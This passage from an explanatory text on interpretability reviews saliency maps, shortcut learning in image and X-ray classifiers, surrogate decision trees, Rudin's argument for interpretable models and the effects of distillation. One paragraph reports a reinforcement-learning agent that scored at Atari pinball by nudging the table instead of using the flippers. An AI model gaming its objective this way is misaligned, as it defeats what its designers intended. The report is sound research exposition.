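| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
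|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who used TCAV and knew about possible signals rejected the spurious model. Explanations may still have made the others more cautious, since the spurious model's median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any type of explanation. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and participants who saw influence functions also gave the normal model a 3. Differences of one point may also be partly noise, since participants told about the signals but shown no explanation gave the spurious model a higher median rating than the normal one.

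Adebayo and colleagues recommend using attributions to check a specific suspicion. The developer should take images that contain the suspected signal, such as a tag, and compute the map for the class it is thought to indicate. The map can highlight the tag even for a normal model, so the developer should also remove the tag and run the model again.

### The tag on the horse photos

Some researchers have found shortcuts they were not looking for. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used collection of 9,963 photos in 20 classes. One was a deep network pre-trained on ImageNet. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that takes a weighted sum of statistics about local edge patterns in several regions of the image. They recognised horses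 about equally well, with average precisions of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

Lapuschkin and colleagues explained both with LRP, which passes the output back to the pixels as relevance. If *z*ᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit *i* to unit *j* in the next layer, unit *i* receives

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ) · *R*ⱼ

For example, if a unit has a relevance of 6 and two lower units contributed 2 and 1 to it, they receive 4 and 2. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixels' scores add up to the output.

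The network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap highlighted the lower left corner. That corner contained a small tag naming the photo's source, and about a fifth of the horse photos had similar tags. Researchers had used the dataset for almost a decade without noticing them.

Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the finding by editing photos. When they removed the tag, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse. These edits are strong evidence because they show how changing the suspected cause affects the prediction, without relying on LRP.

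The Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag and the deep network did not, though the example is sometimes useful as a warning about deep networks. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. The Fisher vector classifier has separate inputs for each region of the image, which makes a tag in a fixed corner easy to exploit, and the network had already learned what animals look like from the much larger ImageNet dataset.

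The network had a different shortcut, which Lapuschkin and colleagues missed when they inspected its heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye. They found it with spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which shrinks the heatmaps of a class to a common size and sorts them into clusters. A person then needs to examine only a few typical maps per cluster. For the Fisher vector classifier, the horse photos fell into four clusters: horses with riders, tags on upright photos, tags on wide photos, and hurdles and other riding equipment. The network's clusters showed that it recognised some aeroplanes by the edges of the image. The network needs square inputs, so a program had extended each photo by repeating its border pixels, which for aeroplanes usually produced a plain blue strip of sky. Filling the added space differently strongly affected the network's output.

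These discoveries are compatible with the experiments of Adebayo and colleagues, because the heatmaps came from images that contained the shortcut. If a fifth of the horse photos have a tag, there is an 89% chance that ten chosen at random include at least one tagged photo. The tag was also far from the horse, so a bright corner in the heatmap looked odd even to someone who did not suspect a shortcut. A blurred background would be much harder to notice. SpRAy helps when there are too many heatmaps to inspect, but only if the shortcut produces a distinctive pattern in them.

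Lapuschkin and colleagues also studied a network that played Atari pinball better than people do. The heatmaps did not highlight the flippers, and when the researchers watched the games, they saw that the network never used them. Instead, it kept the ball passing over a scoring switch by nudging the table just gently enough to avoid a penalty. Watching the games matters more here than the heatmaps, because the maps came from an LRP variant that counts only positive contributions. Sixt and colleagues later showed that this variant can lose information about the output being explained, although this network had only five layers.

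### COVID-19 classifiers that respond to text markers

Early in the pandemic, several research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of these groups had taken X-rays of patients with COVID-19 from one source and X-rays of other patients from another, so any systematic difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks of the same kind on two such datasets. The first combined 408 COVID-19 images, mostly from figures in scientific publications, with 112,120 images from one US hospital. The second used only images from one region of Spain. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a network gives a random positive image a higher score than a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.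 On new images from the sources used in training, the AUC was above 0.99 for both datasets. When they tested each network on the other dataset, the AUC fell to between 0.70 and 0.76.

The fall in performance on the other dataset suggested a shortcut before anyone looked at a heatmap. DeGrave and colleagues also ruled out some other causes. Simpler models did no better on that dataset, and the gap remained when they counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

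To identify the shortcuts, DeGrave and colleagues used expected gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many reference images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often also highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows, the edges of the image and the shoulders. The researchers chose this method partly because they considered it "provably guaranteed to attribute importance to important pixels". The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues shows that this claim is too strong, since a complete method can assign zero to a feature that the model responds to. But DeGrave and colleagues did not rely on the maps alone.

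DeGrave and colleagues also trained generative networks to alter X-rays without COVID-19 until they resembled X-rays with it, and the reverse. The generators changed the opacity of the lungs, a real sign of the disease, but they also added or removed text markers and changed the borders. These changes show how the two groups of images differ, but they do not show which differences the classifiers use, so the researchers ran the classifiers on the altered images. The classifiers reliably predicted the new class.

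Finally, they edited individual images by hand and compared each edit with 1,000 random patches of the same size:

| Edit | Log-odds of COVID-19 before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Negative image given the marker from a positive one | −13.86 | −0.01 |
| Positive image given the marker from a negative one | 10.00 | 4.37 |
| Shoulders of a negative image moved to the top corners | −11.24 | −4.77 |

All three changes were significantly larger than those from random patches. The first raised the predicted probability from about one in a million to 50%. The other two did not reverse the prediction. The positive image still had a probability of almost 99%, and the negative image with raised shoulders stayed below 1%. The classifier uses markers and shoulders but also other features. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where the researchers worked, announced that the models "ignored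 clinically significant indicators". That goes further than the paper, which attributes a minority of the performance to real signs of the disease.

Testing at another hospital would not reveal every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to predict a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and these networks also worked well on the other dataset. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both places, a classifier could use sex as a shortcut without losing accuracy. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explanations should be required before clinics use such models. Their results support a more limited recommendation, because the heatmaps were useful for suggesting which features to edit, and the edits showed that those features mattered.

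### Agreement with radiologists' markings

Another common way to judge a heatmap is to compare it with the region an expert would mark. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022) did this for seven methods, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and LRP. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, on X-rays from 500 patients. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings to show how closely experts agree.

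The main measure was intersection over union, the area shared by two regions divided by the area they cover together. Two 100-pixel regions that share 50 pixels score 50/150, or 0.33. A second measure counted how often the brightest pixel of the heatmap, or the single point chosen by a radiologist, fell inside the outline. Grad-CAM generally did best among the methods, but on average it scored 24% below the three radiologists on the first measure and 29% below on the second. The gap was largest for small findings and those with complicated shapes.

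Accurate classification did not guarantee good localisation. For pacemakers, tubes and other devices, the network had an AUC of 0.97, but Grad-CAM's brightest pixel fell on the device only 36% of the time.

These scores measure localisation, or plausibility to a radiologist, but not faithfulness. Suppose a COVID-19 classifier responds only to a text marker. A faithful map would highlight the marker and score badly because it doesn't overlap the radiologist's outline of the lungs, while a map that always highlights the lungs would score well. A low score can therefore mean that the model uses the wrong region, that the map misdescribes the model, or both. The benchmark paper acknowledges that it can't separate these causes. If the map is at fault, a hospital could reject a sound model because of a bad heatmap, which the paper calls a "nightmare scenario".

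Comparisons with eye movements have the same problem. Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, recorded where five radiologists looked on chest X-rays. On one measure, Grad-CAM maps resembled a radiologist's gaze about as well as another radiologist's gaze did. Even so, the network may have used different information than the radiologists did.

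Plausible maps can also do badly on tests that use the model. In *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, Grad-CAM's maps of chest X-rays looked more focused than those of several other methods. But in a version of the insertion test, the network's average score was 0.594 with Grad-CAM's ranking, 0.683 with randomly chosen pixels, and 0.735 with Guided Integrated Gradients. The paper rightly advises caution about the test itself, because random pixels spread over the whole X-ray may preserve more of the picture than one compact region.

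### Effects on clinicians' decisions

A heatmap could still be useful if it helped doctors make better diagnoses. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Most studies used attributions, and the median study had only ten clinicians. The reviewers rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias.

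Of the 34 studies that explicitly measured effects on decisions, 23 reported an improvement, six had mixed results, four found no effect and one found harm. But some of the improvements may come from the AI's prediction and not from its explanation. In one of the stronger studies, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans under three conditions:

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 82.5% |
| AI prediction | 87.7% |
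| AI prediction and SmoothGrad map | 88.5% |

The review cites the rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as a positive effect, but the prediction alone accounted for 5.2 of the 6 percentage points. Adding the map contributed the other 0.8 points, which were not statistically significant.

The largest clear benefit of adding an explanation to a prediction comes from dermatology. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% balanced accuracy with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the melanomas classified correctly and the harmless lesions classified correctly. The difference was statistically significant, but only 34 dermatologists improved, while 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

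Results from practice are less encouraging. Ud Din and colleagues describe a trial in which 45 emergency department physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM maps while treating patients. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. In a study of 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer, more detailed explanations were harder to understand and made diagnoses worse.

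Clinicians also report that heatmaps leave out information they need. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, surgeons gave saliency maps the lowest average satisfaction score of the explanations they tried. One surgeon said the map shows where the AI is looking "but not whether it's confident about its predictions". Others found that the maps highlighted obvious structures more than the neighbouring areas, where mistakes are most dangerous.

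To catch a shortcut, clinicians would need to recognise when a model is wrong, and higher average accuracy does not show that they can. Only six studies in the review tested this explicitly. In one, researchers deliberately included cases that the AI had misclassified, and clinicians followed the AI in 86% of them. In another, explanations raised clinicians' confidence in both correct and incorrect predictions. The two studies with positive results used systems designed to counter this tendency. One system made it harder to accept the AI's answer without thinking, and the other presented contrasting explanations.

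## A decision tree trained to copy a neural network

A researcher can train a simpler model to give the same answers as the network and then read that model, instead of marking the parts of an input that mattered. LIME fits a simpler model around one input at a time, while a decision tree can copy the network for all inputs at once. Each split in the tree checks a condition, such as whether a patient is over 60, and the result determines which of two branches to follow. This repeats until a branch ends in a leaf, which gives the prediction.

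Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, presented an algorithm called TREPAN for this purpose. A tree learned from ordinary data runs short of examples near the bottom, because each question sends only part of the data down each branch. TREPAN makes up further examples and has the network label them, so that it can consider at least 1,000 examples before choosing each question. It always expands the leaf with the largest value of

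(share of inputs that reach the leaf) × (1 − fidelity at the leaf)

and therefore works first where it can gain the most fidelity. A question may combine several conditions, for example by asking whether at least two of three are true. Craven and Shavlik allowed at most 15 questions per tree and compared the results with C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns trees from the true labels:

| Dataset | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
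|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The extracted trees were more accurate than C4.5's and had fewer questions, on average 10 instead of 155 for protein-coding DNA. But on promoters, the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins, the tree and the network disagreed on one test example in seven, although their accuracies differed by only three percentage points. TREPAN draws the value of each feature separately when it generates examples, so some of them are off-distribution inputs. The tree may use some of its questions to copy the network's behaviour on cases that never occur.

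### The soft decision tree

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, replaced the yes-or-no questions with graded ones. Each inner node *i* has a filter *w*ᵢ, with one weight per input feature, and a constant *b*ᵢ. For an MNIST digit of 28 × 28 pixels, the filter has 784 weights and can be drawn as an image. The node sends the input *x* to the right with probability

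*p*ᵢ(*x*) = σ(β(*x* · *w*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability, and a larger β makes the decisions sharper. If the expression in the inner brackets is 1, the probability is 73% with β = 1 and 99.3% with β = 5.

Multiplying the branch probabilities from the top of the tree down to a leaf ℓ gives the path probability *P*ℓ(*x*). Each leaf has a fixed probability *Q*ℓ(*k*) for every class *k*. Frosst and Hinton call the leaves "bigots", because after training they give the same answer whatever the data. For a target distribution *T*, training minimises

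loss = −Σℓ *P*ℓ(*x*) Σₖ *T*(*k*) log *Q*ℓ(*k*)

The printed formula takes a second logarithm, of the whole sum, which must be a misprint because the sum is negative. Without it, suppose a tree with a single node sends an image of an 8 to the right with probability 0.8, and the right leaf gives "8" a probability of 0.9 and the left leaf 0.1. The loss is 0.8 × 0.105 + 0.2 × 2.303 = 0.54. Training can lower it by raising the probability of sending the image to the right or the probability that the right leaf gives "8".

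Gradient descent adjusts all the filters and leaves together, whereas C4.5 and TREPAN choose one question at a time. Frosst and Hinton found that training tended to get stuck when a node sent almost everything to one side, because the sigmoid is nearly flat there and its gradient is close to zero. They therefore added a penalty for unbalanced splits:

penalty = −λ Σᵢ [0.5 log αᵢ + 0.5 log(1 − αᵢ)]

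Here αᵢ is the average probability that node *i* sends an input to the right, with each input weighted by its probability of reaching the node. With λ = 1, a node adds 0.69 to the penalty for an even split, 1.20 for a split of 90 to 10 and 2.31 for 99 to 1. An uneven split may be appropriate lower in the tree, where a node might have to separate only two classes of different sizes, so the penalty's strength is halved at each level down.

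To distill a network into the tree, they trained it on targets that combined the true labels with the network's output probabilities. They tried this on MNIST, on board positions from the game Connect4 labelled with the final result, and on Letter, a dataset of numerical measurements of capital letters:

| Dataset | Depth | Tree trained on labels | Distilled tree | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
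| MNIST | 8 | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Connect4 | 8 | 78.63% | 80.60% | Not reported |
| Letter | 9 | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% (several networks) |

Distillation closed about half of the accuracy gap between the tree and the network on MNIST, but only a sixth on Letter. Even on MNIST, the distilled tree still made four times as many errors as the network.

### Reading a path of eight filters

A tree of depth 8 has 255 filters and 256 leaves. Frosst and Hinton take the prediction from the leaf with the highest path probability, so the explanation consists of the eight filters on the path to that leaf and the direction taken at each. Averaging over all leaves, weighted by path probability, is slightly more accurate but involves every filter in the tree. Suppose four leaves have path probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first predicts a 3 with certainty and the others an 8. The most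 probable leaf predicts a 3, but the average gives 8 a probability of 60%, which no single path can explain.

Whether a leaf has the highest path probability can depend on filters outside its path, because different filters there could have given another leaf a higher probability. The eight filters on the path are enough to guarantee that its leaf ranks highest if no single branch leading off the path receives more probability than the leaf. If the probability of staying on the path is the same at all eight nodes, it must exceed about 81% to meet this condition. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) avoids the problem by converting a trained soft tree into one with yes-or-no splits and pruning it.

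Some filters are easy to read. In a digit tree of depth 4, one node near the bottom separates only 3 from 8, and its filter detects strokes in the two places that would turn a 3 into an 8. The first filter of the Connect4 tree separates games played at the edges of the board from games played in the centre. But the top node of a digit tree divides ten digits into two groups, and there may be no simple name for what its filter detects.

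*Deep Trees for (Un)structured Data* (2024) argues that soft trees are readable because every node works on the original input. This is an advantage over a hidden layer, whose inputs are hard to interpret. But eight filters contain 6,272 weights, and some may only cancel part of what other pixels contribute, as the weight on age did in the blood pressure example.

Using simpler tests at each split lowers a tree's accuracy. Liu, Wang and Matwin (2018), in *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation*, distilled an MNIST network with 99.25% accuracy into ordinary trees, which test the brightness of one pixel at a time. At depth 8, the distilled tree reached 81.25%, compared with 80.07% for the best tree trained on labels. They stopped at depth 10, with 86.55%, because they considered deeper trees extremely hard for people to understand. The soft tree's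 much higher accuracy at depth 8 probably comes from its filters, which combine hundreds of pixels and also make the tree harder to read.

### Deploying the tree or explaining the network

Frosst and Hinton meant the tree to replace the network when making predictions. In that role, a tree with firm splits provides a faithful account of its own decisions. It doesn't matter how the network reached its answers, because the network only helped to train the tree.

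Regulators expect the French bank BPCE to understand its models, and its fraud checks must finish in a split second, so it has a practical reason to use distillation this way. In *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context*, Biehler, Guermazi and Starck (2022) trained trees on about a million card payments to one online shop, of which 0.07% were fraudulent. The distilled trees came close to the teacher network and beat ordinary trees by more than 10 points on a score that is higher when a model raises few false alarms and catches a large share of the stolen money.

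To say that the tree explains a network that stays in use is a different claim. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) states a common view, that a surrogate can be interpreted in a model's place if the two are similar enough. But Frosst and Hinton say that their tree copies the network's input-output function but "works in a completely different way". The network builds features layer by layer, while the tree makes a series of decisions about the raw pixels.

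The paper does not report how often the tree and the network agree, but their accuracies limit how often they can disagree. Of the 10,000 MNIST test images, the network misclassifies 79 and the tree 324. If the tree repeats all 79 of the network's mistakes, the two disagree on the remaining 245 images, or 2.45%. If they never fail on the same image, they disagree on 403, or 4.03%, and the tree reproduces none of the network's mistakes, which are often what a developer most wants to explain. On Letter, by the same calculation, they disagree at least 14.9% of the time.

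Surrogates for more complicated models can do worse. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) distilled a neural network that chooses switching actions in a power grid into a decision tree with 18 levels and 100 leaves. The tree's first choice matched the network's in 78.3% of test states. In the other 21.7%, the tree would explain an action that wasn't the network's first choice.

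Even if two models agree on every test case, they may use different information. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of a model that predicts from age and criminal history whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both features are correlated with race in the available US data, so a surrogate could reproduce the predictions fairly well by using race, which is not an input to the original model. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary program used in parole and bail decisions, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks it was a mistake to infer this from the linear model. Changing only the race in a person's record would reveal the difference between such a surrogate and the original, but a test on real people's records doesn't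 make that change.

A mathematical example has the same weakness. In *On the Limits of Interpretable Machine Learning in Quintic Root Classification*, Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub (2026) trained a network to tell whether a polynomial of degree five has one, three or five real roots, using 63 features they designed. A decision tree distilled from the network agreed with it on 98.9% of test cases. The tree relied almost entirely on one feature, the number of times the polynomial's sign changes from one turning point to the next. They call this a successful transfer of the network's logic, but the network could have used other features, and they acknowledge that they did not examine its internal representations.

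A separate test on polynomials of degree four used coefficients up to ten times the training range. The accuracy of networks trained on raw coefficients fell from 95.4% to 83.1%, while trees that used exact algebraic quantities stayed at 100%. The result shows how far two models that mostly agree on familiar inputs can diverge on others, although these trees were not copies of the networks.

A surrogate that matched the model on every possible input would correctly predict the effect of any change, even if it computed its outputs by different steps. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a method that compiles a random forest, which combines the votes of many trees, into one equivalent tree. But even checking whether a given tree is equivalent to a forest is NP-hard.

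Tree-learning algorithms are also unstable, and a small change in the training data can produce a completely different tree. Rudin regards this as an advantage, because an expert can choose the clearest of several equally accurate trees. That makes sense when the tree itself will make the decisions. But if several different trees imitate a network equally well, the clarity of one is no reason to think it describes the network better than the others.

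Researchers can look for stronger evidence than matching outputs. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022) mentions "internal fidelity", which compares the surrogate's attributions, such as SHAP values, with the network's. This could catch the surrogate that uses race, but it has the same problems as SHAP. Researchers can also look inside the network. In *Tree-like Decision Distillation*, Song, Zhang and colleagues found that the first third of an image classifier's layers could already separate vehicles from animals with 80.1% accuracy, but could identify the exact class, out of ten, only 34.0% of the time. A claim that a tree's splits mirror the network's steps would need evidence of this kind.

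### Students that add up one curve per feature

An additive model is another student that people can read. It gives each feature its own curve and adds up the curves' values, so a doctor can see how the predicted risk changes over the whole range of breathing rates. In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) trained such students on a network's logits to explain the network.

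They tested the method by giving the network a known property. They trained it on pneumonia data in which measurements such as breathing rate had been sorted into a few bins, but gave the student the original values. The student's curves showed steps where expected. This is better evidence of faithfulness than matching outputs alone, because they knew in advance which differences the network could not distinguish.

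Interactions between features are harder to show. Suppose two independent features are each 1 or −1 equally often and the network outputs their product. The best additive student always outputs zero, so its curves for both features are flat, although the network's output depends on both. Adding a term for the pair solves this, but Tan and colleagues note that such terms make the model harder to interpret.

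More recent work uses a large model to improve an additive model that people will then use directly. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) starts with TabPFN, a transformer pretrained on artificial tables. It finds the feature combinations that matter most to TabPFN's predictions and includes them as terms in an additive model. In a comparison of six models on small regression datasets, the additive model with four such terms had an average rank of 2.37, behind TabPFN (1.63) but ahead of XGBoost (3.30), a popular and much less readable method. The additive model's curves describe its own predictions, so nobody has to assume that TabPFN works the same way.

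### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for models that are interpretable from the start, because a separate explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that matched the black box perfectly could replace it. If the explanation model matches the black box 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and users cannot tell which. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) adds that when the explanation model is sometimes wrong, it can be hard to tell whether that model or the black box is at fault.

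This argument works against surrogates meant to reproduce the whole model. A narrower statement, such as the finding that a text marker raised a COVID-19 classifier's output, can still be accurate without replacing the model.

Rudin also calls it a myth that accuracy necessarily requires complexity. With tabular data and meaningful features, Rudin finds, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a machine-learned list of three rules had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

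- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

A judge can apply these rules by hand and see what they leave out, such as the seriousness of the current crime. The rules also reduce the chance of clerical mistakes. If 1% of entries contain a typing error, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will have at least one error.

Rudin offers a hypothesis for why simple models do so well. Limited data usually allow many different models of nearly equal accuracy, and if this set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one. The existence of many such models is also why the explanations differed so much between equally good credit models.

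Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid black boxes where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The weaker rule seems easier to defend, because it would show how much accuracy an interpretable model loses in each case without assuming that it loses none.

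### Replies about accuracy

Interpretable models can be less accurate than black boxes even on tabular data. In the experiments of *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box had an AUC of 0.917 and an additive model 0.900. A predictor built from the black box's SHAP explanations reached 0.895, and the paper concludes that an accurate black box with explanations works well. But this predictor was no better than the additive model, and the paper acknowledges that an unfaithful explanation could also produce good predictions.

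Rudin's position is harder to defend for images and language. Rudin accepts that the choice of algorithm matters more for raw pixels and sound, and offers prototype networks as an interpretable alternative. Such a network compares parts of a bird photo with typical parts from its training photos and adds up the similarities. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the networks they were built from. However, the comparison comes at the end of an otherwise ordinary deep network, so the user learns that the model scored the bird's head as similar to a sparrow's head, but not which properties made them similar.

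Rudin's article has no comparable example for language. Steerling-8B, the language model trained on masked text, suggests that a more interpretable model need not perform much worse than ordinary models of the same size.

*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* replies that interpretable models cannot handle many real problems adequately, and cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque. This argument is persuasive if the opaque model's advantage holds up in practice. The COVID-19 classifiers lost much of their accuracy on images from other sources, so a high test score alone would not justify choosing the opaque model.

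Others question whether the simple models are as clear as the word "interpretable" suggests. *No silver bullet* points out that the word has no rigorous definition and argues that even decision trees need explaining. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) reports that, in a study in two areas of public policy, interpretable models were not necessarily easier to explain than black boxes. The soft tree is open to this criticism because its paths run through eight filters.

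Interpretable models can also take more work. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) describes the trade-off as one between interpretability and the specialist effort needed to match a black box. For example, on Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub's polynomials, a network reached 84.3% balanced accuracy from the raw coefficients, while a decision tree reached 59.9%. The tree reached 84.2% only after they gave it the number of sign changes, a concept that came from neither model.

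## Small networks trained by larger ones: are they easier to explain?

Most students are neural networks with fewer layers or units than their teachers, rather than decision trees. Developers distill a large network into a student that can run on a phone or other cheap hardware, and the student then makes the predictions itself. People still need heatmaps and similar methods to explain the student, but it might be easier to explain than its teacher, or than a network of the same size trained only on labels. Few studies test both possibilities.

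### The distillation loss

Write *z*ₛ for the student's logits, *z*ₜ for the teacher's, and *y* for the true label, which gives the correct class a probability of 1. Training minimises

loss = (1 − α) · CE(*y*, softmax(*z*ₛ)) + α*T*² · CE(softmax(*z*ₜ/*T*), softmax(*z*ₛ/*T*))

where CE(*p*, *q*) = −Σₖ *p*ₖ log *q*ₖ is the cross-entropy, which for a given *p* is smallest when *q* equals *p*. The number α sets how much the teacher counts relative to the label, and *T* is the temperature. Dividing the logits by *T* weakens the gradients of the second term by about *T*², and the factor *T*² makes up for this.

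Suppose that, for a photo of a BMW, the teacher outputs logits of 6 for "BMW", 2 for "garbage truck" and 0 for "carrot", while a student outputs 6, 0 and 2. Both give "BMW" a probability of 98%, so the label term is the same as it would be for a perfect copy of the teacher. The teacher term exceeds its minimum by 0.03 at a temperature of 1 and by 0.73 at a temperature of 4, so a higher temperature penalizes the student more for rating a BMW as more like a carrot than like a truck.

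Such a student might be easier to explain for several reasons. It has fewer parts to describe. Soft targets might make its outputs smoother, and smoother functions have more stable gradients. Soft targets also carry information about similarities between classes, which could lead the student to learn features that people recognise, such as the general look of a dog.

### Soft targets and units that match human concepts

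Han, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *On the Impact of Knowledge Distillation for Model Interpretability*, tested the idea about similar classes on ResNet-18, a small image classifier. They counted how many units in its last convolutional layer respond to concepts people have names for, using photos in which people had labelled every pixel with objects, scenes, parts, materials, textures or colours. For each unit, they compared the places where its activation was in its top 0.5% with the area labelled as a given concept, such as "dog". The unit counted as a concept detector if the intersection over union of the two areas was above 0.05.

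This threshold is lenient, since two regions of 100 pixels pass if they share only 10 pixels. But the distilled network stayed ahead when Han and colleagues varied both cut-offs.

They also trained a network with label smoothing, which mixes the true label with equal probabilities for all classes. Smoothed labels are soft too, but they give a border collie as much resemblance to a valley as to another dog. The results are averages over three training runs on ImageNet:

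| Training of ResNet-18 | Object detectors | Scene detectors | All detectors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 146 | 41 | 275 | 69.94% |
| Smoothed labels | 107 | 45 | 219 | 70.13% |
| Distilled from ResNet-34 | 155 | 74 | 312 | 70.80% |
| Distilled from another ResNet-18 | 173 | 46 | 316 | 70.63% |

Han and colleagues attribute the increase in detectors to what the student learns about similarities between classes. A teacher's soft targets for one breed of dog give some probability to other breeds, so the student learns what dogs have in common. The effect of temperature supports this explanation. With α at 0.5, the number of detectors rose from 277 at temperature 1 to 343 at temperature 16. The student trained at temperature 1 was the most accurate, at 71.17%, but had hardly more detectors than the network trained on labels, so better accuracy does not explain the increase.

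Other results fit the explanation less well. Distillation from ResNet-34 added 37 detectors, a net 33 of them for scenes, although the argument is about objects. Stronger label smoothing gave 255 detectors and weaker smoothing gave 219, although under the explanation stronger smoothing should have done more harm. The distilled network's probabilities were barely more spread out among similar classes than the ordinary network's, with an entropy of 2.904 compared with 2.899.

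All these comparisons are between a student and the same small network trained without a teacher. They do not show that the student is easier to explain than its teacher, because Han and colleagues did not report the teacher's detectors. The last row of the table comes closest to comparing student and teacher, because the teacher there was also a ResNet-18. If that teacher resembled the networks trained on labels, it had about 275 detectors and its student had 316, so some of the student's detectors would have no counterpart in the teacher.

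The count also measures agreement with human concepts rather than faithfulness. It does not involve the network's output, so a unit that responds to dogs counts even if removing it would not change any prediction.

Han and colleagues found improvements on other measures too. They generated images of simple shapes with a known region that distinguished the classes. Gradient maps of the distilled network marked these regions with a precision of 0.35 and a recall of 0.58, compared with 0.30 and 0.50 for a network trained without a teacher. In a variant of the remove-and-retrain test, the distilled networks' maps also separated informative pixels from uninformative ones better.

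One experiment on text compared two small networks that classified film reviews, a 3-layer one distilled from a 12-layer BERT and one trained on labels. Integrated Gradients attributions matched the sign of 72.2% of the words that people had marked as positive or negative for the distilled network, and 67.7% for the one trained on labels.

Neither these tests nor agreement with radiologists' outlines establishes that the explanations were more faithful. The BERT student was also more accurate than the network trained on labels (51.6% versus 48.4%), so it may simply have learned more about sentiment.

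### Flat probabilities and smooth functions

"Smoother outputs" can mean that a network spreads its probability over more classes, or that its output changes gradually as the input changes. Only the second limits curvature and keeps gradients stable.

Label smoothing raised the entropy of the outputs from 0.49 to 3.35, far more than distillation did (0.54), but it produced the fewest concept detectors. Flat probabilities alone therefore do not make a network easier to explain, as measured by the number of concept detectors.

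There is less evidence about the second kind. In examples from Han and colleagues, the distilled network's gradients follow object edges more closely than the ordinary network's do. This might indicate a smoother function, but the examples do not measure how fast the gradients change, and outlines can appear in gradients for reasons unrelated to what a network has learned.

Soft targets do not always make a student less confident. In *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers*, Abbasi (2026) trained networks to identify the web service behind an encrypted internet connection. Teachers that relied on a planted shortcut passed on their over-confidence to students that were never exposed to the shortcut.

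### Fewer parts, and more depending on each

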